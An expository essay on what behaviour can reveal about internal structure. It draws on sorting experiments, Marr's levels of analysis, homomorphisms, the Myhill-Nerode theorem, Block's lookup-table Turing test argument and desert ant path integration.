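# Inferring formal cognitive structure from behaviour, in brains and in neural networks

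## Behaviour, structure and mechanism: the terms of the question

Scientists have inferred much of what they believe about minds from behaviour. A desert ant walks straight home after a winding search for food, and biologists conclude that it keeps track of where its nest is. People take longer to answer when they have more items to search through in memory, and psychologists infer how the search works. Researchers now reason in the same way about artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units and trained on examples. In each case the evidence is *behavioural data*, which records what a system does in response to its inputs, including its answers, choices, errors and response times, but not what happens inside it.

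Researchers disagree about how much behavioural data can establish. Some hold that behaviour can prove a system has internal states of a certain form, whatever the system is made of. Others reply that two systems can behave alike but work differently. Both claims could be true, depending on exactly what someone infers from the behaviour.

### Two people and one hand of cards

Anna and Ben are each given four cards in the order 4, 2, 5, 3 and asked to put them in ascending order. Anna looks through the whole hand for the lowest card, moves it to the left end, then looks for the lowest of the rest, and so on. Ben works from left to right and slides each card into its place among the cards he has already sorted. Both end with 2, 3, 4, 5, but Anna has used what computer scientists call selection sort and Ben has used insertion sort.

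An observer who sees only the final order learns little more than that both people sorted this hand. Four cards have 24 possible orders, so a single success might even be luck. After a few dozen different hands, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, and the observer knows that each person can put any hand in ascending order. But somebody who had memorised the right moves for all 24 arrangements could do the same.

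The order of moves adds something, though how much depends on the hand:

| Starting hand | Anna's moves | Ben's moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 2 5 3 | 2 4 5 3, then 2 3 4 5 | 2 4 5 3, then 2 3 4 5 |
| 4 3 5 2 | 2 4 3 5, then 2 3 4 5 | 3 4 5 2, then 2 3 4 5 |

In the first hand, the two procedures move the same cards in the same order, so observing the moves cannot distinguish them. They can be distinguished in the second hand, where their first moves differ. Statisticians would call this a matter of *identifiability*, meaning whether the available data could single out one hypothesis among its rivals.

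Anna and Ben also make comparisons in their heads, where nobody can count them. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by hiding the values. Participants saw six images whose order was unknown and could only pick two at a time. If the pair was in the wrong order, the images swapped places, so the researchers could observe every comparison. Selection sort always makes the same 15 comparisons (first position with second, first with third, and so on). Gnome sort, a relative of Ben's method that works through neighbouring pairs, responds to the outcome of each comparison and sometimes needs only five. Of the participants whose procedure the researchers could identify, 80% used one of these two. But they could identify a procedure for only 66 of the 150 participants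 who had nobody to learn from.

Yang, Thompson and Kidd (2025), in *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, gave a similar problem to 123 children aged four to nine, who had to line up six cartoon rabbits hidden behind a wall. The children reached the right order in 39% of trials, against about 20% by chance. In 230 of 667 trials, the child's sequence of comparisons contained the signature of selection sort or of shaker sort, which sweeps back and forth through neighbouring pairs. Random choices would almost never produce either signature. Some of these trials ended in the wrong order because the child slipped partway or stopped after one sweep, so the final order alone would not have revealed the procedure. The other 437 trials fit neither pattern, and Yang and colleagues could not tell whether those children followed some other procedure or none.

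Response times can provide evidence about steps that leave no visible trace, because procedures differ in how fast the work grows with the number of items. Selection sort takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* cards, so going from 6 cards to 12 raises the count from 15 to 66. For any procedure that sorts by comparing pairs, the average number of comparisons grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*. In *The scaling of mental computation in a sorting task*, Haridi, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked adults to sort between one and seven coloured rectangles by height in their heads and press a key when they had finished. They subtracted the time the same people needed to memorise rectangles that were already in order. The remaining time grew roughly linearly with the number of rectangles. This counts against procedures whose time hardly grows and, if each step takes about the same time, against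 those whose work grows as fast as selection sort's.

But between one and seven items, a straight line and *n* log *n* look almost the same, and even a truly straight line would fit several processes. One is bucket sort, which puts each rectangle directly into a slot that matches its height, without comparing pairs. Another is a parallel process, something like a bar moving across all the rectangles at once. The subtraction also assumes that remembering and sorting are additive, which Haridi and colleagues could not confirm.

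A complete record of Anna's moves and their times would still not show how she keeps track of the lowest card she has seen so far (as a word, a picture or a finger on the card), or which nerve cells she uses to do it. In a neural network, researchers can examine the mechanism directly. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to sort lists of numbers. Building on an earlier analysis by McDougall, they report that such a network writes out the sorted list by copying, at each step, the smallest number in the unsorted list that is larger than the one it has just written.

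Components called attention heads do this work, and they did not always divide it in the same way. When neighbouring numbers in the training lists differed by 4.7 on average, the two heads split the range of numbers between them. When the average difference was 2.2, one head learned to copy numbers and the other to suppress copying. Both networks learned to sort, so a correctly sorted list does not show which arrangement produced it.

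### Structures and the maps between them

Anna's procedure and her brain need different descriptions. A *formal structure* is a set of states and the rules for moving between them, whatever the states are made of. "Looking for the third card, lowest so far is the 5" could be one of Anna's states, and a rule would specify what follows if the next card is a 4. A *mechanism* is the particular parts and steps by which a system produces its behaviour. Anna's includes her eyes, her hands and many cells.

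Saying that a system has a given structure requires a way to compare structures, and mathematicians compare them with mappings. For example, the numbers 0 to 5 can be added as if on a clock with six hours, where counting past 5 starts again at 0, so 4 + 3 gives 1. A mapping can then replace each number with the label "even" or "odd". The labels have their own addition, in which two evens or two odds make an even, and one of each makes an odd. Adding two numbers and then labelling the result gives the same answer as labelling the numbers first and then adding the labels. For instance, 4 + 3 gives 1, which is odd, and adding the labels of 4 and 3, even and odd, also gives odd.

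A mapping of this kind is a *homomorphism*. It maps one structure to another and preserves the operations, but may merge several states into one. In symbols, *h*(*a* + *b*) = *h*(*a*) + *h*(*b*), where the plus sign on the left adds numbers and the one on the right adds labels. Here 0, 2 and 4 merge into one state and 1, 3 and 5 into another.

Some groupings of numbers do not preserve addition. If 0, 1 and 2 are mapped to "small" and 3, 4 and 5 to "large", then 0 + 1 is small but 1 + 2 is large. Both sums add two small numbers, so there is no consistent rule for "small plus small".

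An *isomorphism* is a homomorphism that pairs the states one to one, so that the two structures differ only in the names of their states. A dial with six positions, 60 degrees apart, is isomorphic to the six-hour clock. Turning it by 120 degrees and then by 180 turns it 300 degrees in total, just as 2 + 3 = 5. Anyone who knows how the dial turns can therefore write out the whole addition table for 0 to 5, which is impossible from the rules for even and odd alone because "odd" could be 1, 3 or 5.

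For physical systems, it also matters which mappings one allows. Early accounts of what it takes for a brain or a machine to carry out a computation required only some mapping from its physical states to the computation's states, with matching transitions. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), many philosophers came to see this as too lax because of a series of "triviality arguments" that, given enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost any object would count as running almost any program. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore required that the system divide into parts whose causal relations are isomorphic to those in the computation. Geiger and colleagues similarly require that changing something inside the system have the effect the computational description predicts.

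### Marr's levels and multiple realizability

David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of analysis. He explained them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The *computational* level concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr showed why by listing conditions that shoppers expect a bill to meet and that together define addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. The level of *representation and algorithm* concerns how the device represents numbers (thirty-seven can be 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101) and the steps it follows, such as adding from the right and carrying. The level of *implementation* concerns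 the physical device, such as its gears or transistors.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm that a cash register's transistors implement. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that ran a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

Different mechanisms can produce the same function or behaviour, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*. The child and the cash register are one example, because they carry out the same algorithm in different materials. Anna and Ben are another, because they do the same task with different algorithms. Brains may well provide further examples. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer and colleagues, 2017) points out that the same behaviour may arise from alternative configurations of a neural circuit, or from different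 circuits.

Marr thought that behaviour can inform us about algorithms as well as the computational level, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. They became convinced that the brain does not use it, mainly because of evidence about what people perceive, but they kept their account of the computation. By contrast, Marr urged "extreme caution" about inferring algorithms from recordings of nerve cells.

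Errors can also be informative about language models, networks that learn by predicting text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. A procedure that counted the letters one by one should do about as well on 29 as on 30. Ku and colleagues add that algorithm and implementation are not clearly separate in neural networks, so an explanation of how one works may involve both levels.

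### Three claims about what behaviour shows

Suppose a sealed box takes in whole numbers one at a time and lights a lamp whenever the total so far is odd, without ever making a mistake. At least three conclusions might follow, and people often conflate them when arguing about behaviour.

One claim is about the *distinctions* the box must keep. Whatever is inside it, the box must be in a different internal state after a 3 than after a 4, because a further 2 should leave the lamp lit in one case and dark in the other. Similarly, people who use gnome sort must remember where the current sweep began in order to continue correctly.

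A stronger claim is that the box's internal states are related in the same way as even and odd. An odd number takes the box from either condition to the other, and an even number leaves it where it was, which matches the addition table for even and odd. But the lamp behaves identically whether the box has a single two-way switch or stores the full total, and the internal states differ in these two cases. The switch has exactly two states, isomorphic to even and odd. The stored total has a great many, which map onto even and odd only by a homomorphism that merges states.

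The third claim is about the *algorithm or the parts* the box uses, for example that it flips a switch, or that it stores a total and divides by two. Evidence from outside the box can help here, since a box that stores totals might slow down as they get longer, or break down once they exceed its capacity. But such evidence needs extra assumptions about how long each step takes and where each design would fail. A box can tell odd from even without a switch, so showing that it must tell them apart does not show that it contains a switch, nor does opening it and finding no switch show that it fails to tell them apart.

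Piantadosi and Gallistel (2024) defend inference from behaviour in *Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience* with mathematical proofs that certain behaviour implies certain internal structure. *The primacy of behavioral research for understanding the brain* (2021) also defends it, arguing that a well-made behavioural experiment can constrain theories of mechanism more tightly than many neural studies do. Objections come notably from researchers who test language models on grammar. They worry about *shortcuts*, rules that let a model answer a test correctly without having the ability that the test's designers wanted to measure.

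None of the three claims depends on whether a system is made of nerve cells or silicon, so each can be made about a brain or a neural network. The claims are easier to check in a network, because researchers can record every internal value and carry out an *intervention*, setting an internal part to a chosen value to see what changes. Geiger and colleagues note that the only limit is the amount of computation required. Neuroscientists have far less access to the brain. However, the companies that built many of the leading language models do not release their internals, so outsiders can study only the models' behaviour, much as psychologists could study only human behaviour before brain recording.

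Even partial access to a system's internals can help. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) concerns tasks that an animal can master either by rote or by exploiting some regularity in the stimuli, with the same score either way. The researchers could tell such strategies apart by recording from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and analysing many cells together.

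## A machine known only by its answers

Mathematicians have worked out how much behaviour can reveal about a machine with a finite number of states. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, posed the problem in his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (a Gedanken-experiment is a thought experiment). In his machines, the current state determines the output, such as whether a lamp is on or off, and the current state and the next input together determine the next state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the lamp but cannot look inside.

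Moore found that this experimenter faces limits even with the machine's full wiring diagram in hand. Suppose a machine takes the digits 0 and 1 and could be in any of these four states when the experiment begins:

| State | Lamp | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

For any two of these states, some experiment would tell them apart. For example, a 0 turns the lamp on from A but not from B, and a 1 turns it on from C but not from A. But the experimenter has to choose which digit to give first. A 0 sends both A and C to D, and a 1 sends both A and B to C, after which the experimenter cannot tell which of the two the machine started in. So no experiment on a single copy of the machine can establish that it started in A. Moore compared this result to the uncertainty principle in quantum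 mechanics. With two copies in the same state, the experimenter could avoid the problem by giving a 0 to one and a 1 to the other.

Proofs about inferring a machine's structure from its behaviour usually assume the experimenter can reset the machine to its starting state as often as necessary. This is easy with a computer program but not with an animal or a person, who may remember the previous trial.

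The experimenter must also decide what counts as an answer. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott, who simplified Moore's set-up a few years later, treated an automaton as "a black box of which questions can be asked" (quoted in *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra*, 2022). Each question is a string of inputs, and the answer is yes or no.

### Binary numbers divisible by three

In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that uses such yes-or-no answers to determine how many states a machine needs. Suppose a machine reads a binary number from left to right, and its lamp is on whenever the number so far is divisible by 3. Reading a digit doubles the number and adds that digit, so reading a 1 after 101 (five) gives 1011 (eleven). The number is zero before the first digit, so the lamp starts on.

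The lamp is off after both 1 and 10 (one and two in binary). But if each history continues with another 1, they become 11 (three), where the lamp is on, and 101 (five), where it is off. The extra 1 is a *distinguishing extension*, a string of further inputs after which the answer is yes for one history and no for the other. The empty string also counts as an extension, and it distinguishes 11 from 10 because the lamp is already on after 11 and off after 10.

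Two histories belong to the same class if no extension distinguishes them. For this machine, the infinitely many possible histories fall into three classes, one for each remainder after division by 3. If a number has remainder *r* and the next digit is *d*, the new number has the same remainder as 2*r* + *d*. No extension can therefore distinguish two histories with the same remainder. Some extension always distinguishes histories with different remainders. The empty extension separates remainder 0 from the other two, and adding a 1 separates remainder 1 from remainder 2, because 2 × 1 + 1 is divisible by 3 and 2 × 2 + 1 is not.

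Making each class a state gives a complete machine:

| State (remainder) | Lamp | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | on | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | off | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 2 |

For example, the binary number 10101 (twenty-one) takes the machine from state 0 through states 1, 2, 2 and 1 and back to 0, where the lamp is on.

We can label the reachable states of any other deterministic machine with the same behaviour, whatever its material or design. A state is reachable if some history leads to it, and its label is the remainder of that history. The choice of history doesn't affect the label, because if two histories put the machine in the same state, its answers will be the same from then on, so no extension distinguishes the histories and they have the same remainder.

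The labels also change as the table above requires. If a history leads to a state labelled *r*, then adding the digit *d* leads to a state labelled with the remainder of 2*r* + *d*. If *h*(*q*) is the label of a state *q* of the unknown machine, and next(*q*, *d*) is the state that follows *q* after the digit *d*, then *h*(next(*q*, *d*)) = next(*h*(*q*), *d*), where "next" on the right refers to the three-state machine. So *h* is a homomorphism from the reachable states of the unknown machine onto the three remainders.

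A machine needs at least three states to have this behaviour, because all three labels must occur. If the unknown machine has exactly three, the labelling pairs them one to one with the remainders and is therefore an isomorphism. The *minimal machine*, the one with the fewest states that produces a given behaviour, is unique up to renaming its states.

Myhill and Nerode's theorem covers every yes-or-no behaviour of this kind. A finite deterministic machine can produce the behaviour exactly when the histories fall into finitely many classes, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. Piantadosi and Gallistel apply similar reasoning to desert ants, and other researchers apply it to networks trained on routes through a city.

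### Other machines with the same answers

The unknown machine may work quite differently from the three-state one. It could test for divisibility by 3 without ever working out the number's remainder, by keeping a tally that starts at 0, goes up by 1 for each 1 in an odd place (counting from the left), and goes down by 1 for each 1 in an even place. The number is divisible by 3 exactly when the tally is. The tally is 3 for 10101 (twenty-one) and 0 for 1001 (nine).

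A machine that follows this rule needs the tally's own remainder, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and a switch that records whether it has read an odd or an even number of digits. That makes six states, which map onto the three remainders as follows:

| Remainder of the number | Tally after an odd number of digits | Tally after an even number of digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

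No single part of this machine stores the number's remainder. The tally equals the remainder after an odd number of digits, but 1 and 2 are swapped after an even number. Together, the tally and the switch always determine the remainder, as the theorem guarantees.

Two states, or two machines, are *behaviourally equivalent* if they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. In the six-state machine, a tally of 1 after an odd number of digits is equivalent to a tally of 2 after an even number. Moore described a procedure for finding such pairs from the wiring diagram. It groups the states by output, then repeatedly splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same input, until no group can be split further. Applied to the six-state machine, it leaves three groups, one for each remainder. Nobody can tell from outside whether the machine has six states or three,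 or how many more it has that no input reaches.

All this depends on the machine being right about every binary number, and nobody can test them all. A box might work perfectly for a thousand digits and then stay dark for ever. Moore proved that, for any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results but would differ in a longer experiment.

A finite set of tests is enough if the number of states has a known limit. If a machine with *m* states and a machine with *n* states differ at all, they differ on some string of at most *m* + *n* − 2 inputs. Suppose an engineer knows that a box has no more than ten states. To compare it with the three-state machine, the engineer only needs to test the 2,048 strings of 11 digits, because the lamp also shows the answers for all the shorter strings along the way. If the box passes all these tests, it will be right about every binary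 number.

But even a small limit on the number of states can leave an impractical amount of testing. Moore considered machines that work like combination locks. If the lamp stays off until someone enters one particular sequence of 20 binary digits, the machine needs only about 21 states, but an experimenter may have to try most of the about one million possible sequences to find out that it is a lock.

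The uniqueness result also fails for *nondeterministic* machines, in which one input can lead from a state to several others. Such a machine answers yes if any possible path ends in a "yes" state. Take the task of recognising strings that end in 10. One machine has three states that record how much of 10 it has just read: nothing, the 1 or both digits. Another can stay in its first state whatever it reads, but at each 1 it can also move to a second state and then, if a 0 follows, to a third, which is the "yes" state. No machine can do the task with fewer than three states, even with branching, and these two are not isomorphic.

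At each moment, the set of states that the branching machine could be in is one of only three sets, and these follow one another just as the states of the deterministic machine do. So the distinctions that the behaviour requires are still there, but they are between sets of possible states rather than single states.

More detailed outputs can sometimes distinguish machines that give the same yes-or-no answers. For example, one vending machine might take a coin and then let the customer choose tea or coffee, while another selects the drink itself when the coin goes in. Both allow the same sequences of coins and drinks, but a customer who can see which buttons respond would notice the difference. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* makes this point about a pair of machines from the computer scientist Robin Milner, which look alike only because each is a black box.

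### A table that could hold a conversation

For numbers of limited length, a lookup table could replace the three-state machine. There are 2,047 binary strings of up to ten digits, including the empty one, and a box could store a yes or no for each. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined doing this for conversation.

Block was arguing against defining intelligence, at least in conversation, as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Alan Turing's test suggests such a definition. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour, and tries to tell which is which. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers who write one sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then one to everything the judge might say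 next, and so on. They might choose the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. The result is an enormous tree of conversations, and the machine only has to follow the branch that matches the conversation so far and type the next reply.

The theorem's reasoning applies to this tree until the hour ends. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), describes the tree as a finite-state machine that never returns to a state and has a separate state for each history. Suppose that the tree contains exactly what Bertha would say, and that Bertha is deterministic and always starts in the same state. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep" in one conversation and "My name is Michio" in another, a later question about the name is a distinguishing extension. Bertha must therefore be in a different state after each remark, and so must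 the tree.

One can also label each point in the tree with what Bertha would say from there on, for each way the hour might continue. Bertha's own states map onto the same labels, and each new remark changes the label in the same way for her and for the table. The table therefore has all the structure that an hour of behaviour could prove Bertha to have.

The table presumably differs from an ordinary speaker in two ways. First, its branches share nothing. McDermott points out that everything after "Pradeep" could be a copy of everything after "Michio" with the name changed, whereas an ordinary program would store the name in one place and use the same instructions for both. No single part of the table holds the name, so changing one entry would not make it use "Fred" from then on. Second, the table cannot continue past its last entry. It runs out after an hour, just as the list of 2,047 answers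 has none for an eleventh digit, while the three-state machine can keep going with the same six transitions.

Block concluded that his machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. On his view, which he called psychologism, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The processing need not resemble ours. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they conversed as we do but had very different psychological mechanisms. He held only that some kinds of processing are too simple to count as intelligent. This is a claim about the algorithm, which the Myhill–Nerode theorem does not determine, so someone can accept both the theorem and Block's conclusion.

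McDermott rejects the conclusion. He starts from a program that accurately models Bertha's mind and rewrites it mechanically, as compilers do to make programs faster. For example, a step that the program repeats three times can become three copies. Because the conversation has a fixed limit, enough rewriting turns the program into a tree of instructions of the form "if the judge types this, reply with that". The behaviour never changes, and McDermott sees no point at which the program would stop being intelligent.

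The argument shows that a conversation table need not come from scriptwriters. It is weaker as an argument about intelligence, because many small changes can add up to a large one even if none of them is decisive. By the end, all the reasoning that the original program would have done during the conversation has been done in advance, during the rewriting.

Most other replies concern the table's size. Block considered an estimate of 10^1500 conversations for an hour's test. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly using 10,000 common words, and finds about 10^367 possible inputs each time. He puts the total for 50 exchanges at 10^17,500 (multiplying his figures gives 10^18,350, but the difference doesn't affect the point). By comparison, Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10^122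 bits for any observable process.

Block suggested reducing the problem by using Basic English, which has 850 words. But *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay on such tables, calculates that even twenty remarks of ten words each would require 7.6 × 10^585 entries. A tree is smaller because it branches only on what the judge says, but it would still exceed 10^122 entries by the judge's 42nd word.

The list of entries takes up the space, not the number of states. As McDermott notes, a computer needs very little memory to have as many possible states as his table. About 60,000 bits, or less than 8 kilobytes, would be enough. So a small device could make all the distinctions the table makes if it had a compact way of working out the next state.

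Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That seems right for a definition, but someone who wants to know what is inside an actual speaker can also consider physical limits. Stuart Shieber (2006), a computer scientist, argued that passing the test can still be a statistical proof of intelligence, given weak assumptions about what can physically exist. He developed the idea in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). In *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014), he worked out how the longest test a memorising machine could pass depends on the size of its storage and how densely it packs information. Behaviour can therefore rule out a memorising machine, but only when combined with a limit on its size.

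Aaronson focuses on how the resources a program needs grow with the length of the conversation. For a lookup table, they grow exponentially. He knew of no compelling evidence that every program able to pass the test must grow this way. If that were true, no computer in our universe could simulate a person. Today's language models are strong evidence against such a requirement, since they can converse for hours using a fixed set of stored numbers that fits on a few disks.

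Another objection is that the judge could keep talking, without announcing when the test will end. Block answered that people have a limit too, because nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. His imagined critic replies, borrowing an argument from linguistics, that people could go on indefinitely if one ignores death, boredom and limited memory, whereas the table could not. Block "cheerfully" conceded this but pointed out that the argument requires a theory of what is inside people. It treats memory and motivation as separate from the mechanisms that process language, and assumes that the same mechanisms would work with more memory.

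The three-state machine needs a similar idealisation, because any real copy of it will eventually break down. An engineer would still say that the broken copy tests for divisibility by 3, and would blame the failure on a worn switch or a dead battery. But to separate the fault from the design, the engineer needs some knowledge of switches and batteries, and the machine's answers do not provide it.

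## The desert ant's walk home: Piantadosi and Gallistel's argument

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the flat salt pans of Tunisia and Algeria. It may wander hundreds of metres on a winding search for food, but once it finds some, it runs straight back to its nest with no landmarks to guide it. Biologists explain this by *path integration*, in which the ant registers the direction and distance of each stretch it walks and continually updates an estimate of how far away the nest is and in which direction. They call this estimate the *home vector*.

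An ant could also run straight home if it could see or smell the nest. Pisokas and Hennig (2022), in *Can the Insect Path Integration Memory be a Bump Attractor?*, describe a test that rules this out. Experimenters catch an ant at a feeder, carry it to a place it has never been and let it go. The ant runs in the direction, and for roughly the distance, that would have taken it from the feeder to the nest, then starts searching for the nest entrance. In reply to a commentary of the same title by Schwanitz (2022), Pisokas added that experimenters check that no distant landmark, such as a mountain, is visible from both places.

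Desert ants get their direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. To find out how they measure distance, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, trained ants to walk 10 metres along a straight channel from the nest to a feeder and caught them there. They lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles as stilts and shortened others' by cutting them down to stumps. Then they put each ant in a longer channel and noted where it began to search for the nest. They tested the altered ants again later, after the ants had walked from the nest to the feeder on their altered legs. Each group had 25 ants.

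| Legs | Search distance, legs altered at the feeder | Search distance, legs altered before setting out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal (unaltered) | 10.20 m | – |

Ants that got their stilts at the feeder walked 50% farther than normal ants, as expected if they took about as many strides home as they had taken on the way out. If they had measured distance by some other means, such as watching the ground pass beneath them, longer legs should have made little difference. Observing normal ants could not have distinguished these explanations, because the number of strides they take rises with the distance they cover.

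According to *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants*, however, the ants take account of not only the number of their strides but also their length, which varies with speed and load. Stilts and stumps presumably fool the ants by changing stride length in a way this measure does not account for.

### From steps to numbers

The ant is the main example in *Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience*. Piantadosi and Gallistel argue that, under a simple set of conditions, an ant's ability to determine how far it is from its nest logically implies that it has neural structures isomorphic to the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and its ability to search for the nest in the right place implies structures isomorphic to two-dimensional coordinates under addition. They generalise these results to other behaviours, and look for the simplest description of an animal's representations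 that predicts as much of its behaviour as possible.

The derivation below reconstructs the argument along the lines of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Its conditions may differ from those of the paper's own proof.

Imagine an idealized ant in a channel with its nest at one end. It moves one step out or one step back at a time, and it searches for the nest exactly when it has taken as many steps back as out. Suppose that it always leaves the nest in the same internal state, that its state determines whether it searches, and that its state and its next step together determine its next state.

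One ant takes 3 steps out and another takes 5. After 3 steps back, the first ant searches and the second keeps walking. Those 3 steps are a distinguishing extension, so the two ants must have been in different states when they turned round. The same reasoning applies to any two different numbers of steps.

If *q*ₙ is the state after *n* steps out, one more step out takes the ant from *q*ₙ to *q*ₙ₊₁. A step out therefore acts on these states as the *successor function*, which takes each number to the next. It never takes two different states to the same state or leads back to the starting state, and every state on the outward walk can be reached from the starting state by repeated steps. Richard Dedekind and Giuseppe Peano used such conditions to define the natural numbers in the 1880s, and Dedekind proved that any two structures that satisfy them are isomorphic.

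That covers an ant that walks straight out. An ant that also turns back and sets out again may reach the same distance in different states. For example, it might keep one tally of steps out and another of steps back. After 7 steps out and 3 back the tallies are (7, 3), and after 4 steps out they are (4, 0). In both cases the ant is 4 steps from the nest, and its later behaviour will not depend on which pair of tallies it has.

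We can label each state with the distance at which the ant is in it. No state gets two labels, because histories that end at different distances must end in different states. If *h*(*q*) is the label of state *q*, then

*h*(out(*q*)) = *h*(*q*) + 1 and *h*(back(*q*)) = *h*(*q*) − 1,

where "out" and "back" give the next state after a step in that direction, and the second equation applies until the ant reaches the nest. The labelling is therefore a homomorphism from the ant's states onto the natural numbers. It becomes an isomorphism only if we merge states that never make a difference to behaviour, such as (7, 3) and (4, 0).

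A real ant's brain also changes from moment to moment with temperature, hunger and much else. The structure that matches the numbers is therefore made up of large groups of brain states, and each group contains all the states that lead to the same homing behaviour. The argument does not imply that the ant has one cell, or one pattern of activity, for each number.

In the displacement test, ants still walk about the right distance on ground they have never touched, so their record of how far they have walked must be inside them. Without this test, the argument would show only that something differs after 3 and 5 steps, and the difference could be outside the ant. For example, an ant that left a different scent mark at every step could keep its record on the ground.

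### Adding the legs of a journey

On open ground, distance is not enough. Suppose an ant walks 4 metres east, 12 metres north and another 5 metres east. The table gives its position after each leg, with directions measured clockwise from north:

| Leg | East of nest | North of nest | Distance from nest | Direction from nest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m east | 4 m | 0 m | 4 m | 90° |
| 12 m north | 4 m | 12 m | 12.6 m | 18° |
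| 5 m east | 9 m | 12 m | 15 m | 37° |

The ant has walked 21 metres but is only 15 metres from home in a straight line. Home is 9 metres west and 12 metres south of the ant.

A second ant walks 12 metres east and 9 metres north, so it is also 15 metres from the nest. But the walk that takes the first ant home would leave the second 3 metres east and 3 metres south of the nest. If both ants search only at the nest, their states must have differed before the walk. The same argument applies to any two journeys that end in different places, because the walk that brings one ant home always leaves the other somewhere else.

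We can therefore label each state with a position. If the ant walks a further leg *w*, its new label is *h*(*q*) + *w*, adding the eastward and northward parts separately. The order of the legs does not matter, so an ant that walks 12 metres north and then 9 metres east gets the same label as the first ant. As before, the labelling is a homomorphism, this time onto two-dimensional coordinates under addition, and it becomes an isomorphism once we merge states that lead to the same behaviour.

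### Three codes for one position

The table gives the ant's position in both *Cartesian* coordinates (the distances east and north) and *polar* coordinates (the distance and direction from the nest). A brain could store either, but polar coordinates are harder to update. If the ant is at distance *r* and walks a leg of length *d*, its new distance is the square root of *r*² + *d*² + 2*rd* cos *α*, where *α* is the angle between the ant's direction from the nest and the direction of the leg. For the last leg in the table, this gives √(160 + 25 + 40) = 15. Polar updating changes the ant's position in exactly the same way as Cartesian addition, so the two structures are isomorphic, provided that all directions count as one state at the nest itself.

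The ant could also spread the information over many cells. Hempel de Ibarra, in *Insect navigation*, describes a model with eight groups of nerve cells, each of which stores how far the insect has travelled along one of eight compass directions. At the end of the journey in the table, the values would be 12 for north, 14.8 for north-east, 9 for east and −2.1 for south-east. The four opposite directions would have the same values with opposite signs. Plotted in order, the eight values form a wave whose height is the ant's distance from the nest, 15 metres, and whose peak is at the ant's direction from the nest, 37 degrees. By contrast, the network in Park and Kim's *Neural representation for distance and direction of resource for honeybees* (2011) uses a polar form.

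If all these systems worked perfectly, they would send the ant to the same place. They have the same formal structure, so the proof cannot distinguish them, but they might fail differently. In *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory*, Pisokas, Rossler and colleagues tested this on Australian Jack jumper ants. They caught ants at the trees where they feed, made them unconscious by cooling them for 30 minutes, and released them in an unfamiliar place after they had recovered. The ants set off in the right direction but did not go far enough.

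A Cartesian memory would behave like this if every stored value shrank by the same proportion. For example, if each fell to 60%, an ant that was 9 metres east and 12 metres north of its nest would remember 5.4 and 7.2. It would walk 9 metres instead of 15, in the right direction. If each value instead fell by 4 metres, the ant would remember 5 and 8, and its direction would be off by about 5 degrees. Pisokas and colleagues found that a proportional loss fits the ants' behaviour better than a subtractive loss or added noise.

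The ants' walks alone don't settle how the memory is stored, because a polar memory would also fit them if cooling damaged the stored distance and spared the stored direction. Hempel de Ibarra thinks it implausible that insects store the two separately, since both determine the path home. Pisokas (2023), in *On the path integration system of insects*, also argues for a single shared memory, partly because the model with eight groups matches the anatomy of the central complex, the region of the insect brain where signals about heading and speed meet.

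The results from dung beetles, which Hempel de Ibarra also discusses, don't settle whether distance and direction share a memory either. Beetles cooled for ten minutes walked in the right direction but not far enough, and beetles cooled for an hour went off in all directions. Perhaps all the values in a shared memory had shrunk so far that noise obscured them, or perhaps a separate memory for direction takes longer to fail.

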